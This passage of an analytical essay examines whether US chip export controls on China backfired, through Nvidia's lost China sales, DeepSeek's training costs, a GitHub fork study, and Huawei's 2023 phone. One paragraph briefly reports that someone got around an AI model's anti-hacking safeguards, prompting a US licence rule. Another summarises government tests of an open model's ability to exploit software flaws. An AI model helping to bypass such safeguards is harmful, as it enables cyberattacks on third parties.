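The earlier rate may be too high a baseline. The $2.5 billion that Nvidia couldn't ship was due in the last 18 days of the quarter, or $139 million a day, more than twice the rate until then. Deliveries may have been uneven. Chinese buyers may also have been stockpiling, which would account for some of the later fall, but stockpiling can hardly explain a fall of around 99%.

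A bigger problem is that Washington never fully lifted the restriction. It licensed the H20 only for certain customers. Nvidia's *NVDA Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) records that some had licences by late August 2025 but no chips had shipped. Washington approved H200 sales to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but only in small amounts. The chips also had to pass through the US for inspection, which made them subject to a 25% tariff that Nvidia could not pass on to customers.

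The H200 sales of $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 2026 were about two fifths of the H20's sales rate in early 2025. That is a partial recovery, though China's demand for computing power had grown since then. A verdict can also become outdated quickly. An analyst who ran the test in July 2026 would have concluded that hardly any sales were coming back, and in August Nvidia (2026) assumed no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China for the quarter to October.

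### Why most of the sales did not return

Nvidia's lost sales in China have three plausible explanations. Beijing may have wanted Nvidia out regardless of the American restrictions (a confounder), the restrictions may have provoked Beijing into keeping it out (a mediator), or Chinese customers may have switched to other chips and not wanted to return. All three can be partly true, but their predictions differ.

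#### Had customers switched?

Kress gave some support to this explanation in November 2025. She said that large purchase orders "never materialized" because of geopolitical issues and an increasingly competitive Chinese market, according to the call summary reposted by the blog climateerinvest (2025). In its quarterly report nine months later, Nvidia attributed the missing H20 sales to the Chinese government's restrictions and did not mention competition as a reason. A lack of orders is consistent with both accounts, because a company that expects customs officers to stop its chips has little reason to order them.

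Other evidence suggests that many customers still wanted Nvidia's chips. Chinese companies rented them in foreign data centres, and smugglers brought them into China. AsiaOne, citing earlier Reuters reporting, says that several large Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200 chips in 2026, while about 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

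The reported stock of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If those chips were part of the $2.4 billion of sales, they would have sold for an average of at most $4,000 each, far below the usual price. Nvidia may not have recorded most of them as sales yet, or the reported number may be wrong. Even a much smaller stock would suggest that someone expected to find buyers.

The best test would be what Chinese companies buy when neither government restricts them, but clean examples are hard to find. Although Beijing's import limits don't apply to their foreign data centres, Huawei has shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad, so a company may choose Nvidia there for lack of a Chinese alternative. Inside China, Huawei can't meet demand, so a company may buy an H200 only because the Huawei chip it preferred is sold out. Orders that companies placed with both suppliers at the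 same time, with prices and delivery dates, would be better evidence than the number of chips they received.

#### Did Washington provoke Beijing?

Two Chinese actions in Nvidia's account refer directly to American policy. The antitrust regulator preliminarily found that Nvidia had treated Chinese customers unfairly by selling them degraded products, which Nvidia did to comply with the export controls. After American legislators proposed mandatory features in chips, Beijing publicly questioned whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities.

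Neither settles how much responsibility each government bears. A government can cite a foreign rule as a pretext for something it already wanted to do, and an antitrust case against Nvidia was also useful to Beijing in trade talks. The legislators' proposals were not export controls, so if they caused the alarm over vulnerabilities, repealing the licence rule would not have prevented it, unless the proposals were an attempt to enforce the controls.

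#### Did Beijing want Nvidia out anyway?

China's general plans to replace foreign chips are much older than the controls, but they don't show that Beijing would have blocked these particular chips in 2025. Chinese companies bought $4.6 billion of them in ten weeks that year, and Nvidia reports no Chinese obstruction of those sales. Beijing might still have intended to exclude Nvidia once Chinese companies could make enough chips of their own. Restricting the H200 while Huawei was short of supply seems inconsistent with that, but officials may have wanted to guarantee Chinese chipmakers future customers. The imports that got through in 2026 could also fit a policy of filling only the most urgent gaps.

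Dated documents would help most in dividing responsibility. The reported 2024 order for telecom operators to remove foreign chips came too early to be a response to the H20 rule, but it could have been a response to the October 2022 controls. If Chinese officials had drafted purchasing quotas for domestic AI chips before October 2022, the case that they wanted Nvidia out anyway would be much stronger. If they began drafting quotas only afterwards and cited the danger of being cut off, that would support the view that the controls provoked them.

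### When either government can stop a sale

Nvidia says it can't currently make a competitive data-centre chip for wide sale in China that both the US and Chinese governments would approve. Suppose it would sell $6 billion worth of these chips a quarter if both governments allowed it.

| | Beijing allows | Beijing blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Washington allows | $6 billion | 0 |
| Washington blocks | 0 | 0 |

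If both governments block a sale, lifting only one restriction leaves it blocked. Each government can therefore truthfully say that its own restriction costs Nvidia nothing while the other remains, even though the two together cost it $6 billion. No data can show that each government deserves half the blame, though an equal split may seem fair.

The H20 record nearly covers three of the four combinations of American and Chinese policy, with each government either allowing or blocking sales. When both allowed them, Nvidia sold billions of dollars' worth. When only Washington blocked them, from April to July 2025, it sold none, so the American rule caused that loss. From August on, Washington granted licences but Beijing objected, and Nvidia sold $60 million worth. Beijing was therefore the more immediate obstacle in that period, though Washington's permission was only partial.

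What the American controls caused from then on depends on whether Beijing would have blocked the chips without them. If q is the probability that it would have, the expected loss due to the controls is

(1 − q) × $6 billion.

If Beijing's policy was entirely a response to Washington's, q is 0 and the controls account for the whole loss. If Beijing would certainly have adopted the same policy anyway, q is 1 and the controls account for none of it. At even odds, they account for $3 billion a quarter. The division of responsibility therefore depends mainly on evidence about Beijing's motives, and better sales figures would help little.

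### Nvidia's loss and America's

Even a loss that Washington clearly caused to Nvidia's Chinese business may be smaller for Nvidia as a whole. If factories can make K chips, customers outside China want D and Chinese customers want C, then

lost sales = min(K, D + C) − min(K, D),

where min means the smaller of the two numbers. Suppose that K is 100 and C is 20.

| Demand outside China (D) | Sales without the control | Sales with it | Lost sales |
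|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| 90 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| 110 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

When demand elsewhere exceeds supply, Nvidia sells every chip whether or not it can sell to China. It seems to have been close to that position for much of the period. In the November 2025 *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Kress described cloud companies as sold out and Nvidia's installed chips as fully used. In August 2026 the company was still reporting supply constraints. By then it had more than doubled its commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity in a single quarter, from $119 billion to $279 billion. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) puts them at $390 billion by November.

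The formula assumes that factories can switch freely between chips for China and chips for everyone else, which isn't possible for chips that already exist. Nvidia's lead times for some products exceed twelve months, and the H20 appealed to few buyers who could get something better. Nvidia (2025) reported selling about $650 million worth of H20s to a customer outside China, far less than the $4.5 billion it had written off. That write-off and a further $0.4 billion on the H200 in the first half of 2026 were real losses to Nvidia.

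The constraint may change over several years. If Nvidia had been counting on Chinese customers, it could have ordered more capacity, which would raise K and make the lost sales larger. Chips may also stop being the bottleneck. Nvidia warns that shortages of land, power and finance could keep its customers from building data centres, and chips that China didn't buy would then have no other buyer.

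The effect on the United States differs from the effect on Nvidia. When a chip goes to an American cloud company instead of a Chinese one, Nvidia's revenue may be about the same, while American AI developers get more computing power. The 25% tariff on the H200 was a cost to Nvidia but income for the US Treasury, so most of it cancels out in a national total. Even if the lost sales had hurt the country overall, the loss would be a cost of the policy and not a backfire in the strict sense, as long as the aim was to limit China's computing power.

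Nvidia argues that the lasting harm is to its position, because being shut out of China helped competitors build "larger developer and customer ecosystems to challenge us worldwide". Its data-centre revenue more than doubled year on year to $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026, but this doesn't disprove the claim, since such harm would appear only later. Nvidia's warning is limited evidence by itself, because companies have legal reasons to list every serious risk to investors and Nvidia has a commercial interest in looser controls. Better evidence would be whether customers outside China who can choose freely between Nvidia and Chinese chips choose the Chinese ones, and whether those buyers use software written for the protected Chinese market.

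## DeepSeek and China's open models: did scarce chips cause them?

The H800, one of the weakened chips that Nvidia designed for China, became famous because the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train its V3 and R1 models. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), DeepSeek released V3 in late December 2024 and R1, which reasons step by step before it answers, on 20 January 2025. Both came close to leading American models at what seemed a tiny cost, and both were open-weight, meaning that anyone could download their trained parameters and run them.

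Many people concluded that the chip controls had backfired. As Fortune (2026) puts the argument, Chinese developers had little computing power, so they made their models much more efficient, which let them cut prices. Huang agrees that researchers short of computing power "come up with extremely smart algorithms". In a longer version of the argument, the shortage also led Chinese laboratories to publish their models, which then spread around the world.

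### Four links

| Link | What would support it | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| The controls left Chinese labs short of chips | Labs with money to spend cut back their training for lack of chips | Labs had enough chips, or were short of money instead |
| The shortage made them work harder on efficiency | Their efficiency improved faster than that of similar labs without chip limits | Labs everywhere improved at the same pace |
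| The extra effort produced better models | Their models are better than the same labs would have made with more chips | The savings only made up for part of the missing chips |
| The shortage led them to publish the models, which spread abroad | Labs publish more when chips get scarcer | Labs without chip limits publish too, and users choose models for other reasons |

The whole story is true only if all four links hold, so someone who gives each link a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give it a 24% chance.

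### What DeepSeek said about its chips

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the final training run at 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. That cost excludes earlier research and trial runs.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the extra training that turned V3 into a reasoning model. DeepSeek ran 512 H800s for about 198 hours to make a first version and about 80 hours to make R1 itself, and used 5,000 chip-hours to prepare data. At the same rent, the cost was

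(512 × 198 + 512 × 80 + 5,000) × $2 ≈ $295,000.

This matches the widely reported $294,000. *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, in Scientific American, says that sum came on top of roughly $6 million for V3. Neither figure is the cost of running the company. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei cites reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of the H800's generation, worth around $1 billion. If that count is right, V3's final run used about 4% of them for two months.

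The evidence that DeepSeek was short of chips comes mostly from the company. AI Frontiers reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money was not a difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, DeepSeek engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) write that they designed a network that could connect 16,384 chips but installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". These statements support the first link, although Liang regarded the bans as a handicap.

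Zhao and colleagues also explain how they worked around the chip's main weakness, the slow links between H800s in the same server. Nvidia had cut the speed of these links from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second to comply with the American rules. DeepSeek avoided a common training method that depends on them and added faster connections between servers. Part of V3 is a set of 256 "experts", or small sub-networks. Only eight of them process any given piece of text, along with one additional expert that processes everything. To limit traffic between servers, the engineers made sure that those eight were never spread across more than four servers.

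These are real responses to the controls, but an engineer with Nvidia's unrestricted H100 would have needed them much less, because they recovered some of the performance that the rules had removed. Zhao and colleagues also describe techniques that help on any chip, such as compressing what a model keeps in memory while it writes. V3 needs 70 kilobytes per token (a word or part of one), compared with 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Only techniques that help on any chip could have made Chinese models better than they would have been without the controls.

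### A chip that was legal when bought

The US allowed sales of the H800 to China until October 2023. Nvidia said DeepSeek's H800s arrived before the restrictions took effect, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

V3 is therefore weak evidence that controls fail. The rule in force when DeepSeek bought the chips allowed the sale, so we can't learn from V3 what a stricter rule would have done. Chips also last for years, so a ban in 2023 hardly affects what a company with a stock of them can train in 2024. V3 is also weak evidence that scarcity drives invention, because the H800 was a powerful chip, similar to the H100 for AI except for slower links between chips.

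If DeepSeek had trained V3 on smuggled chips, the controls would have leaked, and there would have been less scarcity to explain the model's efficiency. US officials told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had obtained "large volumes" of H100s after the controls began, while Nvidia said that it had used lawfully acquired H800s (Reuters, via CTV News). V3's design supports Nvidia's account of that model, because DeepSeek would have had little reason to work around slow links between chips if it had trained V3 on H100s. We can't tell from the design what other chips the company owned. DeepSeek later acknowledged having some A100s, which it used for early experiments on R1.

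### Laboratories without chip limits

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares the 2.788 million chip-hours used to train V3 with the 30.84 million H100-hours Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar or lower quality. Llama took 11 times as many hours, mostly because V3 activates only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time. According to Zhao and colleagues, training takes about 250 billion operations per token for V3 and 2,448 billion for Llama, or 9.8 times as many.

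Researchers at Google, who had no shortage of chips, published large mixture-of-experts models several years before V3, so the main saving came from an existing idea that DeepSeek improved. But Meta also knew of the idea and still built a model that uses all its parameters for every token. Perhaps a company with plenty of chips can accept the extra computation of a simpler, less risky design, which would fit the scarcity argument.

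Other evidence suggests that training V3 took about as much computing as expected. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to a model of V3's size and predicts 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. This makes DeepSeek's figure believable, but it doesn't explain why the model was so good for its cost, since the formulas don't predict performance.

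Amodei, who heads Anthropic, a competitor of DeepSeek, and supports chip controls, addresses performance. He guesses that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls by a factor of about 4 a year. He also judges that V3 was worse than the best American models of a year earlier by an amount equivalent to a factor of 2 in cost. V3 should then have cost about an eighth as much as they did. He says that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If we take $30 million for illustration, the expected cost of V3 is

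$30 million / (4 × 2) = $3.75 million,

which is less than DeepSeek spent. His conclusion that V3 was "on-trend at best" depends heavily on the 4, though. An estimate that his team published in 2020 put the yearly gain from better algorithms at 1.68. With that number, the expected cost would be $8.9 million, and DeepSeek would have beaten the trend. Amodei has good reasons to think that 1.68 is now too low, but the range is wide enough to include either verdict.

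A later American model was also cheap to train. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the whole process, from the start of training to testing the finished 32-billion-parameter model, took 56 days on 1,024 H100s, or $2.75 million at $2 an hour. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, is a non-profit that faced no export controls but had a limited budget. Olmo 3 is much smaller than V3 and came out almost a year later, but it shows that a lab can train a good model cheaply without a chip ban, and that having little money can have the same effect as having few chips.

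American export controls are probably only one reason Chinese labs focus on efficiency. In testimony to the House select committee on China, the researcher Kyle Chan attributes this focus to the controls, to weaker and scarcer Chinese chips, and to the labs having far less capital than their American rivals. The problems with Chinese chips are partly an effect of the controls, which keep advanced chipmaking machines out of China, but the labs' lack of capital mostly isn't.

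### How much efficiency a backfire would need

In a simple model, a lab's effective computing power is the number of chips multiplied by how efficiently it uses them. Suppose a lab would have had 100 chips without the controls but has 40 with them.

| | Chips | Efficiency | Effective computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the controls | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| With the controls, efficiency doubles | 40 | 2 | 80 |
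| With the controls, efficiency triples | 40 | 3 | 120 |

The controls backfire only in the last row. In the middle row, scarcity has made the lab more efficient, but it is still worse off. The doubling must also be in addition to the gains the lab would have made without the controls.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether labs with few chips gain more from efficiency than labs with many. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. According to the article, a shortage may push a lab towards risky ideas that save a lot of computing power, but most of a lab's computing power goes into experiments, so a lab with fewer chips can test fewer ideas. Many of the biggest advances, including reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google.

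DeepSeek also published its methods, so American labs can use them on far more chips. If a technique doubles everyone's efficiency, a tenfold American lead in effective computing power remains tenfold.

According to the article, training a model on the answers of a stronger one may favour labs with few chips. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. The method might cut the computing power a lab needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. This saving depends on access to American models, and Chinese labs would have had a reason to use the method even without a chip shortage.

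### Chinese and American developers on GitHub

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, look for a wider response to American policy. They combine Chinese policy documents, a list of open model releases, GitHub records, US patent texts, and research papers with data on their authors' countries and evidence of company authorship.

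Their main test concerns forks, copies that developers make of somebody else's GitHub project so that they can change it. They counted forks per project per week around four dates:

- 9 August 2022, when the CHIPS and Science Act became law
- 7 October 2022, when the US announced the first controls on advanced chips for all of China
- 17 October 2023, when it extended them to the H800 and other chips
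- 2 December 2024, when it tightened its rules again

For each date, they compared the surrounding five weeks with the week before the event. They also separated large language model projects from others to see whether forking in general had risen.

Forks of language-model projects rose by an average of 0.143 per project per week in the series that Jin and colleagues associate with China, and by 0.012 in the one they associate with the US. The difference was largest around the export controls. Jin and colleagues consider this consistent with the controls leading Chinese developers towards open AI tools they can run themselves.

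#### Eighteen hours of "China"

The comparison depends on telling Chinese developers from American ones, which Jin and colleagues did by time of day. They counted any fork made when the hour was 17 or lower as Chinese and any later fork as American, which assigns eighteen hours of the day to China and six to the US.

GitHub's public records use Coordinated Universal Time. If Jin and colleagues didn't convert those times, their "Chinese" hours would run from 8 a.m. to 2 a.m. in Beijing, which covers nearly all of a Chinese developer's waking day. Those hours would also include the entire working day in Europe and India, and the morning in New York. The "American" hours would run from 2 p.m. to 8 p.m. in New York.

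If a project receives four forks a week, spread evenly around the clock, three fall in the first series and one in the second. A 10% rise in interest in language models everywhere would then add 0.3 forks to the "Chinese" series and 0.1 to the "American" one, even if developers in China did nothing unusual. Unequal hours alone can therefore produce a threefold difference. The actual difference is about twelvefold, but forks don't arrive evenly, and interest in language models was growing fast around the world in these years. Percentage changes for each series would remove this problem, though they would still mix Chinese developers with Indian and European ones. The locations that many developers give in their profiles would be a much better guide.

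Subtracting the change in other projects doesn't solve the problem either, because it removes a general rise in forking but not a worldwide rise in interest in language models.

#### The wrong weeks

The dates are also a problem. The CHIPS Act mainly subsidized American factories and didn't cut off China's supply of chips. The five weeks after it also overlap with the five weeks before the October 2022 controls, so some days in September count as both after the Act and before the controls.

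Holidays matter here, as they did in the studies of Italy's ChatGPT ban. China's National Day holiday runs from 1 to 7 October. If Jin and colleagues counted weeks back from 7 October 2022, their baseline week was 30 September to 6 October, when most Chinese developers were off work. Forking in China would have risen the next week regardless of American policy. The weeks after 2 December 2024 include Christmas, which would lower American activity more than Chinese activity. V3 was also released in those weeks, which gave developers a reason to look at language-model projects.

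Even a perfect version of this test would measure how eagerly developers copy open projects, many of them American, not why DeepSeek or any other lab published its models.

#### Counting efficiency papers

Jin and colleagues also report that after the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers wrote more about saving computing power, relative to Americans. This bears directly on the second link, but they compare numbers of author contributions, not shares of all AI research. The measure would therefore rise if Chinese researchers wrote more on every topic, and total Chinese output was growing quickly. The data also begin in 2022, which leaves only three quarters before the controls in which to look for an earlier trend.

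Jin and colleagues' evidence that Chinese models have spread is stronger, because it uses the institutions where researchers work. Chinese and American researchers, including those at American companies, mention Chinese open models in their papers at broadly similar rates. US patents hardly mention these models. Jin and colleagues suspect that lawyers and compliance rules keep the names out. That is possible, but the US normally publishes patent applications 18 months after filing, so many applications that mention DeepSeek would not yet have appeared.

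### Why publish the weights?

Scarce chips could plausibly encourage a lab to release open models, because customers it can't serve can run the models on their own chips. DeepSeek had to restrict access to its service after R1's release, according to AI Frontiers, probably because it lacked the chips to meet demand.

But every major Chinese lab faced the same controls, and they made different choices at different times. Epoch AI notes that Baidu kept its models closed until it saw DeepSeek's success, and that Alibaba has recently leaned towards closed releases. Meta, which faced no chip limits, published its models for years, partly so that outside developers would improve them, and later moved away from doing so. Companies in any country commonly publish their models to win developers from a stronger rival.

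The Chinese state also backs open models. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, describes open development and rapid deployment as an organising principle of Chinese AI, supported by the state and shaped to some extent by the controls. According to Jin and colleagues, China made open source part of its national digital strategy in its five-year plan for 2021–2025. That policy predates the October 2022 controls, so it is a confounder when judging their effect. Earlier American measures, such as the Huawei listing, may have influenced it, and later Chinese policies may be partly a reaction to the chip controls. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that the US government promotes open models too, so official support for openness is a poor sign of chip scarcity.

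Low prices probably explain much of the adoption abroad. According to the scarcity argument, a shortage of chips lowered prices by making the models more efficient, but a shortage also raises prices. When DeepSeek previewed its V4 models in April 2026, it said that the larger model, Pro, could cost up to 12 times as much as the smaller Flash because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity" (The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*). It expected Pro's price to fall sharply once more Huawei chips were available.

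### A licence for American models

In June 2026 the US gave foreign customers another reason to prefer open models. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, set out the sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to its Mythos and Fable models |
| Soon afterwards | Anthropic can't quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it disables the models for everyone |
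| 26 June | The department exempts certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos, the more specialised model |
| 1 July | International access to Fable resumes, with tighter safeguards |

The rule also covered foreigners living in the US. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that officials acted after someone found a way around the models' safeguards against hacking. They also cite legal commentators who say the US had never before enforced export controls against access to a running AI model. France's president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might suddenly become unavailable.

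This episode can't explain the rise of DeepSeek, which came more than a year earlier. It may explain some of the adoption of Chinese open models since. If so, the cause is a restriction on American models, not on chips, and the effect belongs in the assessment of a different rule. It will be difficult to separate that effect from the effect of Kimi K3, a very large open model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced on 16 July, only 15 days after Fable returned. A researcher could compare Anthropic's foreign customers with its American ones. Both lost access in June, but only the foreign customers had reason to fear that a similar order would single them out. If they then moved to open models in much larger numbers than American customers did, the licence rule would be a likely cause.

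### Chinese open models in late 2026

The best open-weight models are now Chinese, and they trail the leading American models by some months. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) estimates that its model is about three to six months behind, based on standard tests of reasoning. It also reports that V4-Pro, when working with a million tokens of text, needs 27% as much computation per token as DeepSeek's previous model. That is a large gain in a short time, but a comparison with DeepSeek's earlier model doesn't show whether American labs were improving more slowly.

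The lag is larger on some tasks. British and American government testers, whose results Woodward and Rogoyski summarise, asked Kimi K3 to exploit 41 recent software flaws. It never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the most capable closed models did so with about 20 of the flaws. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, and the most capable closed models did so six or seven times.

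Epoch AI finds that open models have stayed roughly the same distance behind the frontier. One might expect the gap to have closed if scarcity had made Chinese labs much better, or to have widened if the controls had badly hurt them. A constant gap is compatible with both effects being small, or with two large ones cancelling out. The article suggests that the gap in computing power probably hasn't changed much either. If so, the hardest test of the controls will come as American companies build much larger data centres. V4-Flash was partly trained on Huawei chips, but the South China Morning Post reported in 2026 that leading Chinese models still relied on advanced American chips for training.

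Chinese open models have also spread well beyond China. Mike Kuiken, vice-chair of the commission that published *Two Loops*, told The Cipher Brief that 17 of the top 20 models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing open models, were Chinese. Epoch AI notes that several of the most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, are also Chinese. It cautions that this ranking is misleading, because most people who use Claude, for example, probably don't go through OpenRouter. Jin and colleagues attribute part of the appeal of open models to users being able to run and adapt them themselves. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* notes that chip controls may slow the training of the next Chinese model but can't stop a lab from publishing one it has already trained.

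## Huawei's 2023 phone: how each side chooses its evidence

Sixteen months before DeepSeek released V3, Huawei launched a phone that became a test case for American export controls. The Mate 60 Pro came out on 29 August 2023, while US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China. Asia Times reports that the research firm TechInsights soon identified SMIC as the maker of the phone's processor, and that Chinese media said SMIC had used a 7-nanometre process. SMIC had no EUV machines, so it had to print the finest patterns in several exposures on older machines, which probably made the chip expensive.

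When the phone launched, Huawei had been on the Entity List for four years and SMIC for nearly three. In a letter to the Commerce Department on 14 September, ten House Republicans, including four committee chairs, said they suspected a breach of the rules and blamed the department for writing weak rules and granting too many licences (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2023). At a House hearing five days later, the Republican Darrell Issa called the phone proof that China had reached 7 nanometres. Raimondo answered that the launch had upset her and that the only good news was the lack of evidence that China could make such chips "at scale". In October she told senators that the reports were "incredibly disturbing" (Fortune, 2023).

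By April 2024 Raimondo read the phone differently. In CBS News' *Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on U.S. microchip production* (2024), she said it showed that "the export controls are working", because its chip was years behind what the United States had. The interviewer pointed out that the lead was Taiwan's, since the best American-designed chips are made there, and Raimondo conceded the point.

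People who agreed that the controls had failed wanted opposite policies. The House Republicans asked for full sanctions on SMIC and Huawei, criminal charges against executives, and an end to the companies' licences. Critics of the controls cited the same phone as a reason to loosen them.

### What Huawei would have sold instead

Raimondo compared SMIC's chip with the best chips in the world. Others compared it with the point at which the US had hoped to stop China. Hawkins and Diaz (2024), in *Huawei’s 7-nanometer chip breakthrough is ‘years behind what we have’*, note that the chip was generations past that point, which is good evidence that the US missed its aim. Neither side compared the chip with what China would have made without the controls.

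For Huawei's phones, that counterfactual is unusually easy to estimate. In October 2020 Huawei launched a phone whose processor TSMC had made on a 5-nanometre process. An American rule had just stopped TSMC from supplying Huawei, which is why Huawei needed SMIC. Without the rule, Huawei would very probably have stayed with TSMC.

| Outcome in 2023 | What happened | Probable outcome without the 2020 rule |
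|---|---|---|
| Processor in Huawei's best phone | 7 nanometres, from SMIC | about 4 nanometres, from TSMC |
| SMIC's orders from Huawei for advanced phone chips | enough for a flagship phone | few or none |
| SMIC's 7-nanometre process | in use for a mass-market product | in existence, with less practice and income |

The rule left Huawei with a worse chip in 2023 than it had sold three years earlier, and it probably gave SMIC a customer it would not otherwise have won. This result could satisfy an official who wanted to weaken Huawei, but one who wanted to hold back Chinese chipmaking had reason to worry.

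The phone is much weaker evidence about the October 2022 controls. TechInsights found a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine in July 2022, three months before those controls, so SMIC already had the process and had been able to buy many of the machines it needed. The House Republicans may have been right that somebody broke the rules, but SMIC could have made the phone's chip largely with equipment it had bought legally.

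How far should the phone change anyone's mind? Take a person who thinks there is a 30% chance that the controls are backfiring. The odds are 30 to 70, and the person should multiply them by the probability of such a phone if the controls are backfiring, divided by its probability if they are not. Since SMIC already had the process and Huawei had lost its other supplier, the phone was fairly likely either way. If the two probabilities are 60% and 50%, the new odds are

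(0.30 / 0.70) × (0.60 / 0.50) = 0.51,

which is a probability of 34%. Almost nobody who cited the phone in public treated it as a four-point change.

### Phones, AI chips, models or revenue

Advocates on each side first choose which outcome to cite. Issa chose phones, and other critics have chosen DeepSeek's models or the revenue of American chip companies. Supporters prefer computing power, where Huawei is far behind Nvidia. Whether a choice is fair depends on whether the restriction was meant to affect that outcome, and whether the speaker would still have mentioned it if the figures had come out the other way.

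Phones are a poor guide to AI chips because of their size. Suppose a factory's process leaves 0.5 flaws per square centimetre, scattered at random, and any flaw ruins a chip. The share of good chips is then

e^(−0.5 × area).

A phone processor of one square centimetre has no defects 61% of the time, compared with only 5% for an AI chip of six square centimetres. A standard silicon wafer has about 700 square centimetres, so it yields roughly 425 good phone processors or 6 good AI chips. Manufacturers can save some flawed AI chips by switching off the damaged parts, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Raimondo's remark in September 2023 that China could not yet produce at scale was therefore a better argument than her later one that the chip was years behind.

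### Where to start and when to stop

Two accurate descriptions of Huawei's progress are possible, depending on the starting date. Huawei needed less than eleven months to answer the new controls of October 2022, but counting from October 2020, it took three years to return to the market with an older generation of chip.

The choice of starting date also affects the wider argument. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell measure Chinese toolmakers' gains from just before October 2022 to show that the controls sped China up. AI Frontiers starts from the loss of EUV machines in 2019 to show that restrictions held SMIC back. If moving the start by a year or two changes the conclusion, the advocate has to explain why the chosen date is right.

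The end date matters just as much. *Huawei reportedly keeps getting advanced chips* (Lim, 2024) reports that when the Mate 60 Pro appeared, experts thought it could be a one-off. Huawei put its next advanced phone, the Pura 70, on sale on 18 April 2024, three days before CBS published Raimondo's interview. People who dismissed the first phone in the autumn had stopped gathering evidence too early.

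Critics such as Castro tend to make the opposite mistake of leaving the end date open. Both mistakes will be easy to make with the November 2026 rules. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) reports that industry insiders expect a possible short-term disruption to China's supply of AI chips, while the country's chipmakers form partnerships with Chinese suppliers. The rules would probably look successful after six months but might not after five years. It would help to ask both camps now which year they would accept as decisive.

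### Levels and growth rates

Raimondo's "years behind" compares levels, but critics usually answer with growth rates. If China's computing power rose from 1 to 3 while America's rose from 20 to 40, China's would be growing faster but would still be far behind.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1 | 3 |
| United States | 20 | 40 |
| American lead as a ratio | 20 to 1 | 13 to 1 |
| American lead as a difference | 19 | 37 |

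A critic can say that China tripled while America only doubled, and a supporter can say that the American lead almost doubled. The ratio is probably the better measure if the two countries' AI developers compete directly, and the absolute level is better if the concern is whether China's armed forces have enough chips for a particular task. A growth percentage means little without the starting level, because a large percentage increase is easy from a tiny base.

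### Whose words

Raimondo's critics can quote "incredibly disturbing" and her supporters can quote "working", both from remarks she made about the same phone barely six months apart. The remarks don't quite contradict each other, since a chip can be both worryingly good and years behind. But a reader who sees only one of them would get the wrong idea of what she thought.

Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports that Huang conceded in his December 2026 testimony that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Here too, supporters of tight controls can quote the remark as a reason for more enforcement, while opponents can quote it as a sign that enforcement is hopeless. Before relying on a quotation, a reader should check what the speaker said at other times and whether the remark helped or hurt the speaker, and Huang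 had little to gain from acknowledging the smuggling.

An advocate who can choose among four outcomes, four start dates, three time horizons, and either level or growth has 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 96 possible comparisons. Even if the controls had no effect and only one comparison in ten looked impressive for a given side by chance, each side would have nine or ten it could cite.

### A count of stock-market listings

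In September 2026, TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* reported on an analysis by the bank Morgan Stanley, which the South China Morning Post had covered. Morgan Stanley examined 229 companies that listed between 2022 and 2026 on the Star Market, the Shanghai stock exchange's board for technology companies. Around one in five of the 2026 listings worked on "chokepoints", technologies for which China depends on foreigners, compared with fewer than one in ten in 2022. The share contributing to supply-chain self-sufficiency more broadly rose from 41% to about 60%.

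TechRadar also says that 21 of these chokepoint companies listed in 2026. That can't be right if they were one in five of that year's listings, because the total would then be about 105. KPMG (2026) counts 11 listings on the Star Market in the first half of 2026, and Deloitte (2026) expected only 19 on the whole Shanghai exchange in that period. The 21 may be the total for all five years, since 21 out of 229 is 9%.

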